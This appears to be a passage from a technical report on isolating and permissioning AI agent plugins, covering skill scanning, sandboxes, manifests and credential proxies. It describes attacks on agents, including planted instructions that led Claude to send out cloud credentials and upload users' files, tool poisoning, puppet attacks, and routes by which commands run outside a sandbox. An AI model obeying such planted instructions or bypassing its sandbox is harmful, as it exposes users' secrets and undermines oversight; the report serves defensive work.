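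Malicious skills are common enough to justify some checking. *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the antivirus company ESET had examined nearly 900,000 skills and classed more than 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 as malicious. In March it had found about 600 malicious skills among 60,000, so the malicious share fell from roughly 1% to a third of 1% even as the number rose. ESET sells protection against such threats, and its suspicious category is broad because legitimate skills also run commands and read files.

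Most scanners are static, which means that they read a skill's files without running it, and malicious skills whose authors disguise them usually pass. Ji and colleagues therefore built SkillDetonate, which runs the skill in a sandbox and judges it by its effects. An ordinary agent follows the skill's instructions inside a container while the detector watches the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. The detector works in four parts:

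1. **Decoy secrets.** When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the contents. The real secret never enters the sandbox.
2. **Tracking.** SkillDetonate records which processes read and write which files. If a process reads a marked file, everything it writes afterwards counts as marked too, even if the process encrypts the data. If the model later repeats a marker, the text must have come from the sensitive file.
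3. **New instructions.** Some skills write further instructions while they run. SkillDetonate gives these to the same agent to carry out, so that their effects show up as well.
4. **Verdict.** SkillDetonate reports a skill if marked data goes to a destination that is not on the egress allowlist, the list of network destinations a sandboxed process may contact. It also reports a skill that writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

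SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the artificial malicious skills in a benchmark that included disguised versions, and it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless skills. It detected 87.3% in a test on 622 real malicious skills and their disguised versions. The tracking mainly prevents false alarms, which rose to 16% when Ji and colleagues switched it off. Without the third part, detection of skills that unpack their real instructions at run time fell from 95.3% to 30%.

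Most misses occurred because the test agent read a harmful instruction but did not follow it, so there was no effect to observe. Other skills needed an account or a live server that the sandbox didn't provide. A skill can also try to detect a sandbox and do nothing harmful while running in one.

Static scanning is still useful. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of the real skills in their original form, while SkillDetonate detected 87.6%. On the benchmark, Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds per skill and SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a quick first filter, but not as grounds for trusting a skill.

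False alarms matter more to a large hub than to a single operator. If a hub ran SkillDetonate on 900,000 skills, of which 3,000 were malicious, and got the same rates as in the paper, it would catch about 2,600 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 18,000 harmless ones. Only one alert in eight would be correct. The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless test cases. An operator checking one house-style skill would only have to read it closely after a false alarm.

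SkillDetonate would probably not have caught AIR's test skill before installation. Ji and colleagues designed it for skills that contain their whole attack, and the page this skill linked to was still Google's genuine documentation at that stage.

### The lock record

The host should keep the results of these checks in a lock record, with one entry per plugin. Each entry lists the plugin's source and exact version, the hashes, who approved it and when, and the result of any scan with the scanner's version. The entries for the release-notes agent differ as follows.

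| Plugin | What the host pins and hashes | What the hashes cannot cover | When the host asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | The module, its dependencies and each tool definition | The text of the tickets | Any file or definition changes |
| File server | The package, its dependencies, the full start command and each tool definition | The contents of the repository | Any file, definition or part of the command changes |
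| Web-fetch service | The address, the name of its operator and each tool definition | The code on the operator's machines and the pages it returns | A definition, the address or the operator changes, or the approval reaches a set expiry date |
| House-style skill | The commit, every file including the checking script, and a copy of any linked style guide | How the model applies the instructions | Any file or the linked guide changes |

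The web-fetch service needs an expiry date because its code can change without altering anything the host can hash. The date makes someone reconsider the service from time to time, though it doesn't detect such a change.

The host must keep the lock record outside the project and prevent plugins from writing to it. Otherwise, a plugin that replaced its own files could also replace the stored hash, and the next check would pass.

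## Choosing a sandbox for each plugin's code

Checking a plugin against its lock record confirms which code the host is about to run, but approved code can still contain a bug or a hidden attack. So at state 5 of the load sequence, the host starts a sandbox before it starts the plugin. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the plugin still shares with the host, and a fault in any shared part can let the plugin escape.

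### What the plugin still shares with the host

An imported function like the ticket tool runs in the host's process and shares everything with it. Operating systems apply limits to whole processes, so they can't stop the tool from reading a key that the host may read. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the code editor sandboxes shell commands and can sandbox tool servers, but tools without their own process get only permission checks.

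A plain child process has its own memory, so it cannot read the host's variables directly and can crash without crashing the host. It still has the host's access to files and the network. It also inherits the host's environment variables, which often contain keys, unless the host starts it with a clean set.

An operating-system policy adds limits to such a process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, receives every system call a program makes and can refuse those that break the policy. Any process the plugin starts inherits the same limits. Hosts mostly use four mechanisms for this, often in combination:

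- Seatbelt comes with macOS. The host writes a profile that denies everything by default and then lists what the plugin may do. The kernel applies the profile before the plugin's program starts.
- Bubblewrap gives a Linux process its own view of the machine. In a typical setup, which Holmwood describes in *MXC Internals* (2026), it shows the process the whole disk as read-only, adds the writable folders on top, and covers forbidden folders with empty ones. It can also give the process a private network with no connection to the outside.
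- Landlock lets a Linux process give up access to files, and on newer kernels to network ports, without being able to take it back. *cplt*, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, needs Linux 5.13 for this and 6.7 for full network filtering.
- Seccomp filters the types of system call a Linux process may make. It can forbid opening any network socket, for instance, but it cannot tell one file name from another, so it supplements the other Linux mechanisms.

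The sandbox policy has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic points out that an agent with no network limits could send out the user's login keys, while one with no file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

These mechanisms are light because the plugin uses the host's kernel, but this means a flaw in the kernel can let the plugin escape. They also don't necessarily limit the plugin's use of resources. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the documentation for one such tool, states that the tool doesn't limit processor time or memory, so a plugin with a memory leak could still freeze the developer's laptop.

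A container combines a private view of the machine with its own set of system files and, if the operator configures them, limits on memory and processor time. It still uses the host's kernel and depends on the program that sets it up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) discusses a fault in runc, a program that starts the containers in many agent sandboxes. Runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files. Runc's developers fixed the fault in 2024, so operators who keep their container software up to date no longer have it.

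gVisor puts a second kernel between the plugin and the real one. It is an ordinary program that handles most Linux system calls itself and passes a much smaller set of requests to the host's kernel. A plugin that tries to exploit a kernel fault has to get through gVisor first. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, and a few programs fail because they need calls that gVisor does not support.

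A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. The plugin shares only the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between machines, so even a plugin with full administrator rights inside the machine controls nothing outside it. Micro-VMs reduce the overhead by leaving out most of what a normal computer needs. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of independent notes on Microsoft's sandboxing software, the documentation for the NanVix micro-VM says it takes about 100 milliseconds from launch to running code and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. That speed depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the micro-VM boots from scratch each time.

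With WebAssembly, a developer compiles the plugin into a module for an abstract machine, and a runtime executes it. The module can read and write only its own block of memory, and it can open a file or a connection only if the host gives it a function to do so. It can therefore run inside the host's process without the usual danger of imported code, although a fault in the runtime would then expose the host's memory. The main drawback is that a plugin usually needs rewriting if it starts other programs or relies on precompiled native libraries.

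| Boundary | What it stops | Start-up cost | Which plugins it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Nothing | None | None |
| Plain child process | Direct reads of the host's memory | Milliseconds | Functions that share live objects with the host |
| Operating-system policy | Access to files and networks outside the policy | A few milliseconds more | Container tools such as Docker, and some programs that watch files for changes |
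| Container | Access to anything on the host that the operator has not shared, and overuse of resources if the operator sets limits | Often under a second, once its files are on the disk | Plugins that use programs or databases installed on the host |
| gVisor container | What an ordinary container stops, and most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Similar to a container | Those that a container breaks, and plugins that need unusual system calls |
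| Virtual machine | What a container stops, and attacks that depend on sharing the host's kernel | About 100 milliseconds for a fast micro-VM, seconds or more for a full machine | Plugins that control desktop applications or use local databases and devices |
| WebAssembly module | Any file access or connection for which the host supplied no function | Milliseconds or less, once compiled | Most existing plugins, until someone adapts them |

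Apart from the micro-VM figure, the overheads in the table are rough orders of magnitude. The ranking by strength is based on how the mechanisms work, not on a common test. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on the same benchmark.

A well-configured boundary from the middle of the table may therefore protect better than a stronger one with mistakes around it. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in Rashidi's survey, gives agents containers with deliberate weaknesses, including wrong settings and excessive privileges, and capable models can find and exploit them. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself.

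### One sandbox for the agent, the plugin or the call

An operator also has to decide how many sandboxes to use. Each mechanism above can enclose a whole agent, a single plugin or a single call.

The simplest option is to put the whole agent in one sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes how a developer can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a program that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to any process. File tools, MCP servers and hooks then all run within the same limits, which protect the rest of the computer from them.

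The plugins are not protected from each other, however. Let Nᵢ be the set of files, network hosts and secrets that plugin *i* needs. A sandbox shared by *n* plugins has to allow

N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ,

so every plugin gets what all the others need. In the release-notes agent, the file server needs the repository but no network, and the ticket tool needs the ticket system but no files. If they share a sandbox, a hostile ticket tool can read the source code and pass it out through the web-fetch service, which will contact any public address. A hostile file server can take the ticket token and copy customers' tickets into the draft. Neither could do this within its own limits.

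Plugins in a shared sandbox usually run under the same user account, so one can change another's files or stop its process. The agent's own configuration is also at risk. Claude Code has to write to some of the folders it loads settings from, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with this access can add a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code. The runtime blocks writes to the most dangerous of these files, and the operator has to block the rest. On Linux, the runtime decides which files to block only at launch, so it does not cover those in a repository that the agent downloads later.

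A separate sandbox for each plugin removes this overlap. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, recommends wrapping each MCP server in the runtime with its own list of paths and destinations. The operator then has to write and maintain a policy for each plugin, and the host has to carry data between plugins that used to exchange it through shared files. The slowdown seems bearable. IsolateGPT, the research design that keeps an agent's components apart, added less than 30% to the running time of most queries its developers tested, according to Rashidi.

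A sandbox for each call is narrower still. Codex runs every shell command in its own sandbox (*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, 2026), and Claude Code can do the same. This suits a short script, which needs nothing from its previous run. It suits a tool server less well because the server would have to restart for every call, losing its open connections and anything stored in memory.

Even when each call starts a new process, files that one call writes are still there for the next. Holmwood found that Windows Sandbox, one of the virtual machines available through Microsoft's software, stayed running between executions in the June 2026 preview, so one script's side effects could persist into the next. Hyperlight, another of the virtual machines, returned to a saved snapshot before each run. Rashidi cites a research system, DeltaBox, that saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds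 by storing only what has changed.

A product's sandbox setting may not cover plugins. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic states that local MCP servers and hooks run outside it with the user's full access. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, by contrast, runs MCP servers inside its sandbox by default once the user turns sandboxing on, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

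### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different sandbox boundary in each of three products. It says each choice depends on what the agent needs to access and how well the typical user can supervise it.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. This is meant to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. The container's files last for only one session, and the code can't access files on the user's computer, so this pattern would not suit an agent that works on a local repository.

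Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs that they were paying less attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox, based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, that lets commands write in the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Code no longer had to ask about actions within those limits, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

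The sandbox lets commands read most of the disk unless the user restricts this. An internal exercise in February 2026 showed the risk. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for suspicious text would not have caught the instruction because it came from the user. Either blocking access to the credentials file or blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the attack.

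Claude Code can also run commands without its sandbox. The program that decides whether to apply the sandbox runs outside it, and when a command fails, Claude may ask to retry it unsandboxed. Anthropic notes that the retry runs without a prompt if the developer has already approved all commands of that type. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start. Startup can easily fail on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where a standard security rule blocks bubblewrap until someone adds an exception. An operator who relies on the sandbox should turn off both behaviors.

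Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer, because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the disk: the one the user selected and Claude's configuration folder. Login details stay in the computer's own password store.

### Why parts of Cowork moved out of the virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran the agent loop inside a virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine had the authority to let a command run on the host, so a cleverly worded instruction or a careless click couldn't cause one to run there.

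Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine for reliability. It judges that this weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but the loop also reads web pages and plugin output, and it now does so on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer confines the damage from a bug in the loop, and the rule against exceptions now depends on the loop enforcing it.

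The local MCP servers moved for other reasons. Inside the machine they were hard to audit, and updates to the machine broke software they depended on. Some also had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database, and could never run inside. Moving them out eased these problems, but it also gave them the same access as any other program the user installs, and administrators now have to decide which ones to allow. The file server in the example is much less isolated as a result. In the first version, it could have reached only the folders shared with the machine, but now it could read everything in the user's account.

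If a server can't run in a virtual machine, an operator can restrict it with an operating-system policy on the host that allows access to the one local database it needs. This protects less than a virtual machine because the server uses the host's kernel, but it would still keep the file server out of the user's other folders.

Virtual machines have another cost, which is that they hide what happens inside them from a company's security software.

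### Microsoft's single policy for several sandboxes

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is meant to let developers write one policy for an agent that runs on several operating systems, instead of the usual one for each. The open-source software reads the policy in JSON format and translates it for whichever sandbox the developer selects. The policy lists which paths a program may read, may write and may not access, and sets rules for the network and for interface functions such as the clipboard. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and the first stable version on 7 October.

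MXC's sandboxes, which it calls backends, cover most of the range in the table above. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation for quick tasks such as running generated code, session isolation under a separate Windows account for longer work, and plans for micro-VMs and Linux containers. For process isolation, MXC uses AppContainer on Windows, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that the micro-VMs were still experimental in October.

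The same policy has not always had the same effect on each backend. Holmwood found that in the preview, a list of permitted network hosts worked on some systems but allowed contact with any host on macOS, because Seatbelt cannot filter by host name. An operator who had tested the policy only on Linux could have shipped an agent with no network limit for Mac users. By October the macOS backend rejected such a list, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, and its documentation advised developers to put the list on a proxy instead. Rejecting the list is much safer because the developer learns that the rule doesn't work.

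Differences remain in products built on MXC. GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes* promises "a consistent isolation experience regardless of your operating system" for Copilot's local sandbox. GitHub's own settings guide and Holmwood's reading of the code give a more mixed picture:

| Setting | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed hosts | The sandbox forces all traffic through a proxy that applies the list | The sandbox forces all traffic through a proxy that applies the list | A program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly |
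| Local network switched off | A command can still reach a server it started itself | A command cannot reach even a server it started itself | Host lists do not work, because they need this setting on |
| Deny one folder | An empty folder covers it | A rule in the profile refuses access | The command fails if this version of Windows cannot enforce the rule |

The host list matters most for security. A plugin on Windows can bypass it by not using the proxy, so the list is not a reliable defense against a plugin written to steal data. The local-network setting mainly affects reliability, since a plugin that starts its own small web server would work on Linux but fail on a Mac. For the denied folder, GitHub has made Copilot fail closed, so the command does not run if Windows cannot guarantee the rule.

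The backends also handle permitted writes differently. Under bubblewrap, the file server would write directly to the draft. NanVix, the micro-VM, gives the program a copy of the folder and copies changes back after a normal exit, but not after a time-out. A call that timed out mid-write would therefore leave a half-written draft under bubblewrap and an unchanged one under NanVix.

A process container runs a program as the user but removes some of its access, while a session container starts with a new Windows account and grants that account access to particular folders. Holmwood could not determine from the preview's code how much access the new account has to files that any account on the computer may read.

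A shared policy format still saves work, and Microsoft probably maintains the translation better than most developers would. But a backend may not enforce the whole policy, so the developer should check what each one enforces. MXC's logs of blocked accesses can help with this, but according to Clubic they exist only for process containers on Windows.

It is less clear how much to trust MXC overall. During the preview, Microsoft warned that no MXC profile should count as a security boundary. It removed the warning the day before the stable release, but the independent notes record that no backend changed then, and their author still treats MXC as a guardrail against accidents. That may be too cautious for process isolation on macOS and Linux, because Seatbelt and bubblewrap are well tested outside MXC, but it seems reasonable for the experimental backends and for network rules on Windows.

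### Remote code and written instructions

None of these mechanisms can confine the web-fetch service, because it runs on someone else's computer and a sandbox only restricts code whose requests go through the local kernel or runtime. The host can still use a separate process to run the small client program that receives the service's replies, in case a malformed reply exploits a bug in the client.

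The written part of a skill has no process for a sandbox to confine. The house-style instructions take effect when the model reads them, whether inside a virtual machine or outside it. Anthropic similarly notes that isolating Claude Code does not change what data it sends to the model.

### Boundaries for the release-notes agent

The developers can move the ticket tool out of the host's process and run it as a small local server under an operating-system policy. The policy can be short because the tool needs only its own code and libraries, the ticket system's address and one token. The developers will have to replace direct function calls with messages, which is a modest amount of work for a tool that takes a query and returns text. The tool could stay inside the host's process as a WebAssembly module, but this is worth considering only if all its libraries can run in WebAssembly.

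An operating-system policy is also the best choice for the file server, which should run in its own sandbox with no network access. The server has to work on the real repository, so a virtual machine would need access to the same files and could not protect them any better. The virtual machine's separate kernel would help only against a server that attacks the kernel, and an operator who seriously suspects that should not install the server. The policy should allow writing to a folder that contains only the draft, not just to the draft itself. Many programs save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which often fails when the sandbox permits access to only one file. The operator should set a memory limit separately.

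The web-fetch service gets no sandbox as long as another company runs it. If the team runs its own copy, a gVisor container or a micro-VM would suit it. Its code is the most likely of any plugin's to be attacked, because it processes pages written by strangers. It also needs nothing from the developer's computer, so strong isolation would break very little. The sandbox must not have access to the team's internal network, or a request for an internal address could return private pages.

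The house-style skill's checking script should run in a new sandbox for each call, with read access to the draft and no network. The script keeps nothing between runs, so it can start fresh each time, and a problem with one draft cannot affect the next. If the agent runs the script through a general shell tool, the operator has to make sure these narrower limits apply to it, because the shell's own sandbox may allow writing anywhere in the project.

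## Granting files, network and credentials

A sandbox enforces whatever policy the operator gives it, so a careless policy can make strong isolation ineffective. For example, a virtual machine with the developer's whole home folder inside it protects none of the files in that folder. The operator has to work out what each plugin needs, list it in the plugin's manifest, and have the host grant only that.

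### Working out what a plugin needs

Most of the evidence about a local server is available before it runs. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a way to detect MCP servers that misuse their access to files. The method uses the start command, the parameters that hold file paths, the tool's description and the source code. A language model drafts a policy from the first three. The system then adds the libraries and settings files that the code needs in order to run, and checks that a harmless call still succeeds.

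A policy that lets a plugin work may still grant permissions it doesn't need. *Aletheia* (2026), a method for testing the permissions that a coding agent's rules request, runs a task with every permission, then again from the same starting files with one permission removed. If the second result passes the same tests, the task did not need that permission. An operator can do this by hand for a small plugin, but should repeat the runs because the model may do the task differently each time. A permission that the plugin needs only when something fails will also look unnecessary in a run where nothing fails.

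A set of permissions is minimal for a task if the task succeeds with the full set but fails when any one permission is removed. Some tasks have several minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's. For example, if the company also exports its tickets to a shared folder every night, the release-notes agent could read them with either a token for the ticket system or access to the folder. Neither grant contains the other, so the person who approves the plugin should see both options.

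### The file server's manifest

The capability names below come from the permission system that *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) introduces for MCP servers. The other fields are illustrative.

```json
{
  "name": "release-notes-files",
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "description": "Reads a product repository and writes one draft.",
  "tools": ["list_files", "read_file", "search_files",
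            "file_info", "write_draft"],
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
                   "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"],
  "grants": {
    "read": ["/work/product"],
    "hide": ["/work/product/config/internal"],
    "write": ["/work/notes-draft"],
    "network": [],
    "secrets": []
  },
  "expires": "2027-03-01"
}
```

The server's author can fill in the manifest down to the capabilities. The operator adds the grants, because the author cannot know where the repository is on this machine or which of its folders are confidential. The `hide` entry covers the internal configuration that a planted request could otherwise get the agent to publish. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends an expiry date like the one here, along with a signature that ties the manifest to its publisher.

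The host turns each grant into a sandbox setting. For files, it uses mounts, which make a host folder available inside the sandbox.

| Grant | What the host sets up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | A read-only mount of the repository | The server can open the change log but cannot alter the code |
| `hide` | An empty folder mounted over the internal configuration | The server finds no files there |
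| `write` | A writable mount of the draft folder | The server can save the draft and nothing else |
| `network: []` | No network connection | The server cannot send anything out itself |
| `secrets: []` | A clean set of environment variables | The server starts without the host's keys |

The ticket tool's manifest would differ in the last two rows, which would list the ticket system's address and one token. The host turns the address into a firewall or proxy rule.

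Claude Cowork offers another kind of mount, which lets a program write files but not delete them. Anthropic also warns of an easy mistake with symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Suppose the repository contains a link called `docs/latest` that points to the developer's login keys. If the host checks the path as written, the path appears to be inside the repository, so the host allows the read. The operating system then follows the link and opens the keys. To prevent this, the host has to resolve the link and check the real location before allowing the read. Even then, a plugin that can write to the folder might change the link between the check and the read. A sandbox that contains only the mounted folders avoids both problems because the keys do not exist inside it.

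### How well AgentBound worked

AgentBound follows the Android model, in which an app declares the kinds of access it needs and the system blocks the rest. To build their list of capabilities, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched each to the Android permissions it would require. They then compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropped phone-only items, merged overlapping ones, and added desktop functions such as environment variables and the clipboard.

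A server starts with no permissions. When the agent first runs, the user turns each general capability into a specific permission by choosing a folder or a network host. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the server. Otherwise, it runs the unmodified server in a Docker container with the matching mounts, firewall rules and environment variables.

Few existing servers have such a manifest, so the researchers tried to generate them. They selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a public directory and could download 296. For each one, a small language model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which a larger model merged into one. According to these manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% needed environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them. Other capabilities were rare.

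The researchers then posted 96 of the manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers whether they were correct. Seventy-one got no reply. Of the other 25, developers accepted 17 and rejected four, and four were still under discussion. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 92%, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

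No developer named a missing capability, but two of the researchers found some when they compared the generated manifests for 48 servers with ones they wrote by hand. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), and 23 of the 29 disagreements were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. The agreement rate overstates the generated manifests' accuracy, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities compared, so a blank manifest would have scored around 80%. Omissions are less worrying than excess permissions, since a plugin that lacks a permission usually fails visibly, while nobody may notice one that has too many. One developer objected to such an excess and asked for access to named environment variables instead of all of them.

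The researchers tested AgentBound's security on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight and failed to stop five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only the attacks that touched files, the network or other system resources.

| Attack | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or vulnerable server code | Four servers that contacted an unapproved host or misused files or the shell | An SQL injection into a database the server needed, and a flaw that touched no system resource |
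| Tool poisoning | Both servers tested | None |
| Rug pull | The one server tested | None |
| Prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in text the model reads | One attempt to read private files | Two that affected only the model |
| Puppet attack, in which one server's description changes how the model uses another server | None | The one server tested |

"Stopped" here means that the theft or damage failed, although the poisoned descriptions still reached the model. The test is small. The researchers also wrote the manifests for the second collection themselves during testing, so an operator who knows less about the attack might grant more access.

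AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. It also delayed server startup by up to about 0.4 seconds. An agent waits far longer than that for each reply from the model, so speed is not a good reason to run a local server without limits.

At startup, the container installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so an install script runs with unrestricted network access. If the container already holds the mounted files and secrets, a malicious script could send them out. The host can avoid this by installing the package in a separate container with no mounts or secrets.

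### Misuse within granted permissions

The SQL injection and the puppet attack succeeded because they used only access that the servers legitimately had. In the puppet attack, the description of a time-telling tool contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the model made through another server. Each transfer was a permitted call with a valid destination. A sandbox can check whether the policy permits an operation but not whether the user wanted it, a limitation that Bühler and colleagues call the semantic gap.

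*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a gap in tool-level permissions with a banking task. The user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and raise the monthly rent payment, but an attacker has planted text in the letter. The legitimate call updates the rent order, while the attacker's call updates a different order to pay the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a policy that lists permitted tools has to allow both or neither.

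Narrower rules can close part of the gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a host can apply them, including which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments it may use, and how much of the output returns to the model. Arguments matter most for the web-fetch service. The file server has no network connection, but the model reads its output and can put that text into a web address that the service then fetches. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) argue more generally in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that network isolation helps little when one agent connects several servers. The host can collect the links in the change log before the model starts work and later refuse to fetch any other address. The model could still write something false or confidential in the draft, because its task requires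 it to write there.

Sharma and colleagues also measure how much unneeded access a defence leaves open. They offer the defence calls that a task does not need and give each call *c* a weight w(c) that grows with the harm it could do. The score is

leakage = (sum of w(c) over the unneeded calls the defence allows) ÷ (sum of w(c) over all the unneeded calls).

A defence that refuses every call scores zero for leakage, so one study separately reports the share of necessary calls that each defence lets through. It tested five defences on 97 tasks. Two defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the one that leaked less. Operators therefore don't always have to give up usefulness to get tighter permissions.

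### An allowed domain grants every function there

An egress allowlist can still let data leak through an allowed destination, as Anthropic discovered in Claude Cowork. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work, but that API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

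PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed the fault two days after Cowork's preview release and attributed it to a known weakness in Claude's code-execution environment that Anthropic had not yet fixed. The developer Willison (2026) noted on 14 January that the allowlist was meant to prevent this kind of theft.

Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a grant of every function at that domain. To fix the flaw, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine, so requests with the attacker's key are blocked. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

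AgentBound's firewall would not have blocked the upload either. It looks up the addresses of the permitted hosts at startup and then filters by address alone, so it cannot distinguish between accounts or functions on the same host. The ticket tool needs a stricter rule if the company shares its ticket service with other companies. A proxy should allow only queries that read tickets, and only with the company's own token. Otherwise, a hostile plugin could copy data into someone else's account on the service.

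### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

AgentBound gives a server its permitted secrets as environment variables. This is easy to set up, but the server can read the secret, so it can also leak it. A host can avoid the problem by keeping the ticket token in a proxy outside the sandbox:

1. The ticket tool sends its query to the proxy without a token.
2. The proxy checks the address and the type of request against the manifest.
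3. If both match, the proxy removes any credentials already in the request, adds the company's token and forwards it.
4. The proxy returns the reply.

The proxy has to read the request, so the tool must either trust the proxy's encryption certificate or send it unencrypted within the machine. A compromised tool could still make any request the proxy allows, but it could not take the token and use it elsewhere.

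The token should permit only reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that approval does not fix a credential that grants too much access. If the ticket token belongs to an administrator, approving one harmless query does not limit what the tool can do with the token. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for a single session, and Anthropic notes that the token can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

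Some researchers go further and grant access only for a task or part of one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out an agent's permissions from each written assignment, which was impractical for human employees. An agent cannot misuse a credential that it never receives, however capable the model is. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses access that stays open after the work that justified it has ended, using a system that grants a permission for one step and then revokes it. In the release-notes agent, the host could withdraw the ticket token once the agent has read the tickets, and only then let it fetch web pages. A hostile page could not start new ticket queries, though the tickets already in the context would still be exposed.

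### When to ask the user

Hosts often ask the user to approve actions instead of setting tight limits in advance. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, so most of the interruptions didn't change what the agent did. The users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests were probably reasonable. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

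The sandbox makes it easier for users to take the remaining prompts seriously, but no person reviews the decisions made inside its limits, so those limits have to be right. A sandbox with open read access still exposes valuable files, such as the cloud credentials stolen in Anthropic's internal exercise.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will remain a good safeguard as agents run longer commands and work in groups.

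Another option is to let a second model decide which actions to allow. Claude Code's auto mode does this and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but by Anthropic's count it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, note that the 17% comes from 52 selected cases. They cite an outside stress test in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions never reached the second model. Auto mode may be a reasonable addition to a sandbox, but it misses too many actions to replace one.

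Approval prompts are better used for actions that nobody can undo. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that prompting for every low-level operation hides the decision the reviewer is supposed to make. To identify the important actions, Sharma and colleagues weight each one by whether it is reversible and whether it affects other people. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user gets a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects someone else gets 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user gets 9, and an irreversible action that affects others or moves money gets 27. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a similar principle, under which an agent can gain authority during a task but meets more resistance as the consequences grow.

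A host can apply this by refusing whatever the manifest does not cover, allowing reversible actions within it, and asking about the rest. A read changes nothing, but nobody can take back a secret once the agent has sent it out, so the host should block access to confidential files instead of asking for permission to read them. For the release-notes agent, the host then routinely asks only whether to publish the finished notes, when the developer has to read the draft anyway.

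### How agents use privileges they don't need

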